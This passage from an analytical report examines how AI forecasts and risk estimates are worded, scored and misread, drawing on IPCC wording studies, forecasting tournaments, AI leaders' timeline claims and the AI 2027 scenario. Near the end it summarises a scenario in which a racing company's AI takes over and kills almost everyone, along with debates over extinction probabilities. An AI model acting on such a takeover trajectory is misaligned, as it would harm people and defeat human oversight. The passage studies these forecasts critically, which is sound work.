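Without figures, readers took the extreme phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and a quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The median reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Clumsy wording may partly explain this. One sentence called it "very unlikely" that heat waves would *not* become more frequent, and anyone who lost track of the negatives would have answered far too high. The table helped only a little, even though it was one click away. Putting figures in the sentence helped more, but it cut the share of answers outside the IPCC's range only from 53% to 41%.

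A later study gave similar results in 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes 25 samples with almost 11,000 usable responses. In every sample, the public read the sentences as meaning probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of people read the phrases as the IPCC does, rising to 40% when they also saw the numbers, so most people still misread them. One of the researchers thought that people's own opinions affected how they read the phrases, which printed figures can't prevent.

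If readers treat AI forecasts in the same way, a careful forecaster will sound like the timid one who moved all her probabilities halfway to 50%. If the careful forecaster calls a 5% risk "very unlikely", the typical reader may think she means 33%. Officials with technical staff may do better than the volunteers did, though policy officers in Wark's survey tended to attach lower probabilities to the same words than analysts did.

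Budescu recommends always printing a range beside the phrase and narrowing it when the evidence allows, as in "likely (65%–75%)". The 2009 experiment supports narrowing the range, because a group that saw ranges only 5 or 10 points wide understood the forecasts as correspondingly more precise. A forecaster can therefore use the width of the range to tell readers how firm her estimate is, which she can't do with a phrase or a percentage alone.

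### How much accuracy words throw away

Giving numbers is useful only if forecasters can tell a 60% chance from a 70% one. Otherwise, as some intelligence officials argue, the extra digits add no information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in a geopolitical tournament between 2011 and 2015. They sorted each forecast into a broad category, replaced it with the category's midpoint, and measured how much the Brier score worsened.

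| Style of wording imitated | Categories | Average worsening, all forecasters | Average worsening, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We judge", "we believe" | 2 | 31.4% | 562.0% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 3 | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Seven equal steps | 7 | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Seven steps of the 2015 US intelligence scale | 7 | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their original scores were so good. A few questions also inflate the averages, and the median loss with two categories was 142%. Suppose a superforecaster correctly gives an event a 3% chance. Rounding this to 25%, as a two-category scale would, raises her expected Brier score from 0.029 to 0.078, which is more than two and a half times as bad. If she correctly gives another event a 60% chance, rounding this to 75% worsens her expected score only from 0.24 to 0.26. Coarse wording therefore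 does the most harm to accurate forecasts that are close to 0% or 100%.

The bottom row of the table shows that replacing numbers with seven phrases with well-chosen boundaries barely reduces the average forecaster's accuracy. But the calculation assumes that readers translate every phrase into the midpoint of its category. The IPCC's readers didn't do this, so the real loss of accuracy from using words would be larger.

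In the example of the office that protects hospitals, a 2% risk and a 30% risk would both count as "low" on a three-step scale. The office would treat both as about 17%, the midpoint of that category, so it would prepare for all 100 cases and spend 1,000 instead of 600. Many estimates of catastrophic AI risk also fall in the lowest third of the probability range.

The tournament can't show that forecasters are able to make such fine distinctions about transformative AI. They made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say that their data don't cover forecasts several years ahead. A forecaster who gives 37% for an AI milestone in 2040 probably can't justify choosing 37% over 35% or 40%.

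Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found that numbers did not make people more willing to act, which is evidence against a separate worry that numbers make a guess look scientific and so encourage reckless decisions. Participants read short stories about decisions such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue, with the chances of success factors given either in words such as "likely" or in numbers such as "65 percent". Among 1,458 online respondents, support for action was 0.45 points lower on a seven-point scale with numbers than with words, while in the main group of 208 officials it barely differed. People who saw numbers were also more willing to wait for further information.

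The same researchers also found that when people had to produce probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially if they were already poor forecasters. This is some reason to prefer a coarse word from a novice and a percentage from someone with a track record, although novices may not disclose their inexperience.

### What would count against "as early as 2026"?

Leaders of AI companies often say that something "could" happen. Kent noticed that the word has two meanings. "The Soviets could develop a new radar" may mean that there is some chance they will, or only that they have the ability. Wark's respondents most often put "could" at 50%, but 40% of the analysts were more than 10 points away from that. The 50% is also doubtful because Wark recorded a range as its midpoint, so someone who thought "could" covered everything from 10% to 90% was counted as saying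 50%.

In September 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in an essay called *The Intelligence Age* that it was "possible" that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would arrive in "a few thousand days". He added that it might take longer, but he was confident of getting there. More than a quarter of Wark's respondents refused to put a figure on "few", and the most common answer among the rest was 2 to 4, which would mean arrival between early 2030 and late 2035. Because Altman said only that this timing was possible, he would not be proved wrong if superintelligence arrived in 2028 or had still not arrived by 2036. He was confident only that it would arrive eventually, and that claim has no deadline by which it could be proved wrong.

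A month later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that "powerful AI" could come "as early as 2026", though it might take much longer. He meant, roughly, a system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. If 2026 ends without such a system, that won't prove his claim false. Arrival in 2025 would have counted against it, because "as early as" sets an earliest date. To show that he was wrong to say "could", a critic would need to prove that arrival in 2026 was already impossible in 2024.

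In March 2025, the author's company, Anthropic, cited this essay in advice to the White House but dropped the hedge, saying that the company *expected* powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. That is a much stronger claim than the essay's, and it would be wrong to attribute it to the essay. If no such system exists by the middle of 2027, that will count against the company's forecast, though not decisively, because Wark's analysts most often put "expect" at 80%, and an 80% forecast should fail one time in five.

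Amodei could have given one probability for the end of 2026 and another for the end of 2030. If he had no idea of the odds, he could have said so and used "possible" in Kent's sense. Even if he had given a percentage, people would still have argued about whether a given system was smarter than a Nobel prizewinner. Budescu and colleagues make the same point about an IPCC forecast of a "large abrupt" change in ocean circulation, since readers may disagree about what counts as large as well as how unlikely the change is.

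### Can anyone put a number on human extinction?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor say they think governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They do not object to academics or companies making such estimates, only to using them to justify laws. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic that her probability is right, and that all three fail for extinction risk from AI.

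A forecaster might argue *inductively*, from how often similar things have happened. Car insurers set prices this way, because they know how often similar drivers crash. Human extinction caused by AI has no such comparison group. People have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that the difference from car insurance is one of degree, since choosing any comparison group takes some judgement.

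A forecaster might argue *deductively*, from a theory of how the world works. This is possible for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, can work out how frequency falls with size, and can use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. For AI, some forecasters assume that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't show whether people would keep control of the system.

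A probability is *subjective* when it expresses only the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call such numbers "feelings dressed up as numbers" and note that they vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave something close to zero. The reasons they wrote down were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

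A good track record can justify trusting a forecaster who can't explain her reasoning, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could do so for forecasts about AI. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, and the second does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, each would need to make about a trillion forecasts before the first was 95% likely to have the better Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of exaggerating tiny risks is impossible to detect.

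This conclusion is too strong. The number of questions is so large because the forecasters answer different ones, and luck on ordinary questions outweighs the tiny difference between the forecasters. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and about 80,000 questions would be enough. Only about 800 of those would concern such rare events, and the rest could be dropped. A tournament with 800 questions would be a lot of work but possible. The problem of comparison would remain, because someone who is good at forecasting rare floods may know nothing useful about AI.

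Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting its dangers, and some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on anyone who says 0% and turns out to be wrong, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to lean towards the top of her range. They add in a footnote that the rules reward her for reporting the average of her range. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the average is about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but 50 times the lower one. Anyone comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected loss needs that average, though Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a possible distortion.

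Differences between forecasters' estimates also matter only for some decisions. The median expert and the median superforecaster would agree on a precaution worth taking if the risk is above 0.1%, but disagree about one worth taking only if the risk is above 1%.

### The number implied by a refusal

Defenders of subjective probabilities reply that a probability isn't meant to show how much the speaker knows. In a 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defended giving probabilities to one-off events partly on these grounds. Suppose you toss a fair coin and a bent coin, and you have no idea which way the bent one favors. You should give heads a 50% chance in both cases, though you know much more about the fair coin. The probability describes your willingness to bet, and you can describe your evidence separately.

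Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander. They object that estimates of extinction risk from AI are unreliable and unjustified, though they say this could change. They would prefer that people worried about extinction simply say so, because policymakers turn the numbers back into vague impressions anyway. A listener can learn from a probability what the speaker believes, but not whether to be alarmed. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered the experts by describing herself as an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%.

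Another reply is that a decision depends on a probability even when people refuse to state one. If an official at the hospital office rejects a precaution as not worth the money, her decision makes sense only if the risk is below the office's 10% threshold, though she may never have thought of a number. Stating the number would at least let other people challenge it.

This is a good argument against officials who use uncertainty as an excuse to leave things as they are, but it gives only an upper limit on an official's estimate of the risk. It also assumes that she was weighing expected costs. If she rejects the precaution because she thinks the state has no right to impose it, her decision implies nothing about her estimate.

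It does apply to some of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A commenter on their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk, since uncertainty "cuts both ways". Anyone who says that a policy would probably raise a risk is comparing two probabilities, even without giving numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend the claim in a later essay. They also want policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible, and the same commenter asked why those policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk turned out to be high.

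### Meaningless, unreliable or illegitimate?

Some people think probabilities for events of this kind are meaningless. Friedman and colleagues quote the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating such probabilities and that "we simply do not know". If he was right, Kent's phrases are no better than percentages, because "probable" is also a claim about odds, and forecasters could say only that an event is "possible". The tournament is decent evidence against Keynes for politics over a few months. Rounding off the forecasters' probabilities made them less accurate, so the fine distinctions must have contained some information.

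Even official probabilities can be hard to interpret. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, notes that the IPCC calculates its likelihoods with two kinds of statistics, one based on long-run frequencies and the other on degrees of belief. Dethier concludes that phrases such as "very likely" mean only that the evidence fits a hypothesis to a certain extent according to some method. If so, an official can't safely treat "very likely" as a probability and multiply it by the cost of a flood. AI forecasters who say plainly that their numbers are degrees of belief avoid this confusion, though the numbers may have other flaws.

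The disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is mostly about whether governments may act on a probability that the forecaster can't justify to skeptics. They appeal to the principle that a liberal state should not restrict freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans companies from releasing powerful models for anyone to download, it should be able to tell those companies why, and a forecast of 3% is a weak reason on its own. By this standard, even an accurate forecast may not be enough to justify a law if nobody can explain it.

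Governments do act on unexplained judgements about one-off events. The 1951 warning was secret, and its odds came from a committee's opinions, yet American officials took it into account in their planning. However, preparing for a war abroad is different from restricting citizens at home, and Narayanan and Kapoor allow a lower standard for less drastic measures. They think governments could reasonably use forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects to prepare for disruption, provided the milestone is worth forecasting. They agreed with a forecasting site's 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but thought it nearly useless for policy because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

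Someone who fears extinction can also appeal to the principle of legitimacy, saying that she never agreed to let companies expose her to this risk and that her objection is reasonable too. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so for them her objection isn't enough. Better forecasts wouldn't settle this dispute, because someone who accepts their view of the burden of proof can believe the risk is 3% and still oppose a ban, and someone who rejects it can support a ban even if she thinks the 3% is little more than a guess.

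## Have AI forecasts been too confident or too cautious?

Nobody can score forecasts of transformative AI yet, but many predictions about test scores, company revenue and the use of AI at work have now come true or failed. AI has mostly progressed faster than forecasters expected, so people tend to say that they were too cautious. This can mean that they expected too little progress or that they expressed too much doubt, and the record supports different conclusions about each.

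### A forecast in the wrong place and a forecast that is too narrow

Suppose a forecaster gives a median and an 80% range for each of ten test scores. If her forecasts are good, about eight scores will fall inside her ranges and about half will beat her medians. If nine scores beat her medians but eight still fall inside her ranges, the ranges are wide enough and she should move them up. If three scores land above her ranges and three below, her medians are fine and she should widen the ranges.

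A run of misses on one side is harder to diagnose, because the ranges may be only too low or also too narrow. Suppose a forecaster's ranges are 10 points wide and six scores land above them. If all six overshot by similar amounts, adding the same number of points to every forecast would have captured them all. If one overshot by 2 points and another by 40, no single shift would have captured both, so her ranges were too narrow as well as too low.

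Of the two ways to correct a forecast, widening its range and moving its median, only the first adds a hedge. A forecaster who moves her median from 2040 to 2032 now expects an earlier date but may be just as unsure as before.

### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In mid-2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected the best model to score 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored far above 20%, so the forecasts were too low and their ranges were much too narrow.

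Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 held up well. The MATH score of 69.6% was at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The result on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, was at his 66th percentile. Both results were near his medians, though two questions are too few to show much. The other forecasters in the contest again predicted scores that were too low.

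The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts from a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters disagreed about human extinction. At the time of scoring, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome on four AI questions.

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
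|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did worse on every AI question. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

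Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. Pooling their forecasts made them much more accurate, but still no better than the formula. The Forecasting Research Institute says this was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which a formula can easily predict.

### The expert panel since 2025

The Institute then set up a regular survey, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). It surveys 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, and puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

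| Question | Median expert's forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% | at least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by the end of 2030 | 33% | as above |
| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
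| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | 10% chance | a claimed solution in September 2026, not yet verified |

FrontierMath problems might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Only 23% of the experts had given a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, and the median member of the public had said 50%. Todd, who reports the 94% result, is a member of the panel.

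The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming. The median expert was wrong by a wide margin, but the test is small. A reader of the report pointed out that the hard set contained 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. The four leading models at the time of the survey had solved only one problem each but three between them, so the new model solved just two more than they had together. Even so, the experts' forecast for 2030 came true almost at once. Todd gives an even higher score, 53% by the end of 2025.

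The third benchmark comes from METR, which times how long skilled people need for software tasks and checks which tasks AI can complete. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest task AI could complete was one that takes people 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected that length to slightly more than double by the end of the year, and it doubled within three weeks. The superforecasters' median forecast was 3.5 hours, slightly higher than the experts'.

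Some forecasts look too cautious because they started from a figure that was too low. According to Todd, most of the panel's forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure turned out to be 5.7%. But Murphy and colleagues had shown respondents a starting figure of 2% for late 2024, taken from an early draft of a study whose later version implied about 4.1%. Anyone who said 4% was therefore predicting that usage would double in about a year. If the 5.7% is comparable with the revised figure, usage grew by only about 40%, so these forecasters overestimated growth.

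### Todd's own misses, and the surprise in mathematics

Todd scored his own forecasts as well as other people's. When he joined the panel in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and was close to his 2030 forecast by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026, less than half of what he says AI had scored by the end of 2025.

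Todd did better on METR's task lengths, forecasting about 6 hours by the end of 2026, with a range of roughly 5 to 9. His median of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Of the five panel forecasts he tallies, he counts three as inside his ranges and two as much too slow, though some deadlines have not passed. This is weak evidence that his ranges were too narrow, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster giving 80% ranges would miss two or more out of five about a quarter of the time.

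AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. Todd cites a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven, the one about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd had given a 7% chance of this kind of result by the end of 2027 and calls his estimate "woefully off".

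Mathematicians have not yet validated the Navier–Stokes proof, and Todd says checking it could take several years. OpenAI also claims to have solved hundreds of other open problems, and these should also be treated as claims until other people have checked the proofs. If the Navier–Stokes proof fails, the researchers' estimate of 2054 could still be good for the Millennium problems, though a poor guide to AI's progress in mathematics generally.

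The wording of the questions also matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the panel's median expert gave a 10% chance of AI solving or substantially helping with a Millennium problem by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many of those with low forecasts pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, which they thought made the early dates almost impossible to meet whatever AI could do. Someone who gave 2% for 2027 for this reason may have expected a proof much sooner than a reader would infer from that forecast.

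Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter, because the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish its proof. In June 2026 the median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030 and a 25% chance of one after August 2045. Only 17 people had contributed. If a journal publishes OpenAI's proof in 2028, the median will have been too late, but the forecast's range will have included the actual date. The survey's median of 2054 can't be judged this way, because a median alone doesn't show how unsure the researchers were.

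Some sceptics left no such room for error. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's progress in mathematics. When Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy", which implies a probability near zero. If the main results hold up, Marcus was overconfident and also underestimated the pace of progress.

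### Ranges that cannot all be right

Even before the outcome is known, researchers can sometimes show that a group of forecasters is too confident. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people questions about the future of AI and had them give ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answers. The ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of the respondents could be right.

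Suppose four people forecast a test score, and each claims to be 90% sure that it will fall within their range. The ranges are 10–20%, 30–40%, 50–60% and 70–80%. At most one range can contain the score, so at least three people must be wrong. This shows that the group is overconfident even before the score is known, though any one of them could still be an excellent forecaster. Nobody can tell yet whether the group's forecasts are too high or too low overall.

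The same reasoning applies to the Institute's panel. Murphy and colleagues find that 49% of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. If the forecasts were bell-shaped and equally wide, at most about 89% of the experts' 90% ranges could contain the answer, and only if it fell in the middle of the group. The panel's disagreement therefore does not prove that its ranges are too narrow. That maximum would fall to half, as in Carlini's exercise, only if the experts' disagreement were about two and a half times as large relative to their own uncertainty.

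However, the answers have not fallen in the middle of the experts' forecasts. If an answer is one standard deviation above the average of the experts' medians, only about 73% of their 90% ranges would contain it. Experts' ranges could therefore look reasonable beside their colleagues' and still be too narrow, because they all underestimated the same thing.

### Forecasts that expected too much

Some forecasters who expected rapid progress were about right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasts from 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media, with the actual results. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on a test of machine-learning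 research. But they expected 88% on a test of fixing software bugs, where the best result was 80.9%, and 62% on a cybersecurity test, where it was 82%.

The FrontierMath forecast suggests that the later surprises could have been avoided. These respondents predicted a score of 40% for the end of 2025, and they did so months before Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026. They were less accurate about revenue and public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

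Leaders of AI companies have tended to predict dates that were too early. Todd estimates that when they said something would happen within six months, it usually took six to 18 months. In January 2025, the head of Google DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, within "a year or year and a half". High forecasters on the panel often cited this as strong evidence. The problem later turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and the claimed solution came from OpenAI about two months after the year and a half had passed. If the proof holds up, the head of DeepMind was much closer on the date than the median AI researcher, though wrong about which company would solve it.

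The leaders' most important forecasts are still unresolved. Murphy and colleagues cite leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. On average, the panel's experts gave only a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would look most like a rapid-progress scenario, which was the closest of three scenarios to what the leaders describe. Todd derived his rule from much shorter-term predictions, so it would be risky to apply it to these dates, for example by turning every three-year forecast into one of three to nine years.

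Todd and most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. This was a fairly easy forecast, since national statistics usually don't change much over 18 months. But the result is evidence against the assumption that rapid progress on tests would quickly transform the economy.

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam's November 2026 comparison, gives another reason to doubt the tests. It uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own researchers' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, AI could complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one, at nearly nine hours.

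Part of the gap arises because METR records how long a generally skilled programmer would take, while an expert in the field might finish up to ten times faster. Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and many tasks in real research can't be marked this way. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if task lengths doubled every four months in both settings, real work would lag the benchmarks by less than two years. Naam thinks the lag is much more serious, because task lengths at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends implied.

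These figures are good evidence that a long METR horizon doesn't mean AI can do a day of real research unaided, but weaker evidence that AI is improving slowly. Researchers choose which tasks to give AI, and as it improves they may give it harder and vaguer tasks of the same length. Success rates would then rise slowly even if ability rose fast. Giving successive models the same sample of real tasks could settle this.

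### One surprise or dozens?

Many of the underestimates have the same cause, so counting them separately overstates the evidence that forecasters have a strong bias. Todd explains that AI began to improve faster in 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last. It did, and the continued improvement raised scores in mathematics and programming, lengthened the tasks that AI could complete and probably increased revenue too. A forecaster who misjudged the trend would have been wrong about all of these.

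*Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* calls correlated questions an "unsolved and thorny problem" in judging forecasters, and proposes weighting questions to help correct for it. The weights can make a large difference. For the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament, we can treat each group's probabilities as a single forecaster's. If the outcomes were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. If a single cause would produce either all four or none, the chance of all four could be as high as that of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The evidence favours the experts by about 65 to 1 on the first assumption and by less than 4 to 1 on the second.

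The same problem affects the argument that AGI must be closer because every forecasting method now gives earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues say that agreement between surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power strengthens the evidence, since these methods are independent. The methods do use different techniques, but the people who answer the surveys, trade in the markets and build the models have all watched the same AI systems improve. Their forecasts would probably move together even if everyone were overreacting to the same few years of progress.

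The faster trend since 2024 can't explain every miss, though. Steinhardt's first contest ended in June 2022, and its forecasts were also far too low. So forecasters have been surprised in the same direction at least two separate times, which is modest evidence of a lasting tendency to underestimate progress on AI tests.

A forecaster should correct herself more when her misses come from more separate surprises. Suppose she has answered 20 questions and the outcomes exceeded her median forecasts by 20 points on average. Part of this may be a lasting bias, and part may be luck that could go the other way next time. If she initially expected bias and luck to be about equally large, and both follow a bell curve, she should add the average miss multiplied by n/(n + 1) to her next forecast, where n is the number of separate surprises. She should add 19 points if all 20 misses were unrelated, 10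 if one surprise caused them all, and about 13 if two did. She should raise her forecast in every case, but keep its range wide enough to allow for another surprise.

### Does "too slow" mean "hedge less"?

This record is not a good reason for most forecasters to stop hedging. The panel's forecast for AGI illustrates why. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%.

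An expert who decides that she has underestimated the pace of AI progress should move these dates earlier. If she instead hedged less by narrowing her middle range from 2039–2065 to 2045–2055, she would lower the chance she gives to arrival in the 2030s, when her past errors suggest she should raise it. How far she should move the dates depends on how much weight she puts on test scores. If she thinks Naam is right about real research, having underestimated progress on FrontierMath is only a weak reason to expect AGI much sooner.

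The record also doesn't show whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. In the survey of forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

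The record counts against one kind of hedge, which is to forecast the midpoint between two possible trends. Todd says that his forecasts were often halfway between the old, slower trend and the new one. Suppose the slower trend leads to a test score of 40% and the faster one to 90%, and a forecaster thinks them equally likely. She might publish "65%, give or take 10 points", but the score will fall outside that range whichever trend continues. If the faster trend continues, her estimate will have been too low and her range too narrow. She would have done better to publish "about 40% if progress returns to its old rate and about 90% if it doesn't, and I think these are equally likely". This wording has more hedges, and readers can see from it that a score near 90% wouldn't surprise her.

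## What happened to the caveats in AI 2027?

The AI Futures Project set out its doubts in full but still became known for a single date after it published a scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025. The group has since documented what its members believed and when, so readers can check which caveats were lost, and when.

### A story with a year in its title

AI 2027 describes the near future month by month. AI systems take over coding in early 2027, then the rest of AI research, and by the end of that year they are much better than the best humans at every mental task. The story then has two endings. In one, the leading American company keeps racing against China, and its AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and makes its AI safer, and humanity survives.

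In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, explained why they wrote a story. Many people said that an AI takeover "could" happen, but hardly anyone had worked out what it would look like. A detailed scenario gives critics something to disagree with, and it reaches people who wouldn't finish an abstract argument. Lifland accepted that specific claims are less likely to be true than vague ones. He recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals the story's AI ends up with. Even a story with only 20 independent details, each 80% likely to be right, would have about a 1% chance of getting them all right. The authors took more care over the main points, including the timing, where they tried to write what they thought most likely.

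The year in the title was originally the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had thought since late 2022 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2027. By AGI he meant AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, when co-author Eli Lifland's median was 2031. Setting the story a year or two later would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the team left the dates alone. Lifland says basically everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, close to the mode.

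A forecaster's mode, the year she considers most likely, is a sensible date for a story but a poor summary of what she expects. In the invented forecast at the start of this report, that year had only a 12% chance.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* points out that the scenario emphasised its authors' uncertainty several times. The authors also published numerical forecasts alongside the story, and they included a second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them look too sure of it. But both endings follow an intelligence explosion in 2027, so the second one didn't make that date look less certain.

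### Was the model as rigorous as it looked?

AI 2027 supported its story with research appendices and simulation code. The computational physicist titotal published a long critique of its forecast of a "superhuman coder", an AI much faster and cheaper than a human at the coding that AI research requires. According to titotal, the code and graphs made a set of guesses look like rigorous research.

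In one version of the AI 2027 model, the length of task that AI can complete doubled in 4.5 months at first, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the last. The doubling times add up to 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, after which the AI in the model can do tasks of any length. The starting point makes no difference, so even an AI that could do only a nanosecond of human work at the outset would reach infinity after the same 45 months. The first version of the code also treated the 10% as certain, although the results depended heavily on it. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the past data, and they put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from within a year to never.

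Lifland defends the accelerating curve by arguing that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length. A curve that doubles at a steady pace never reaches that point, because it always implies some maximum task length. In the original model, he gave the accelerating curve a 45% chance and steady doubling another 45%. His argument is a decent reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show that this will happen within four years. He told AXRP that the shape of the curve is very hard to set and that he relied partly on his intuitions about how much harder long tasks are than short ones.

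Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and promised to fix most of them. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and asked what better model people should use for their decisions. They first wrote that the criticisms would not significantly change their median, then edited this to say that the resulting changes plausibly might. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

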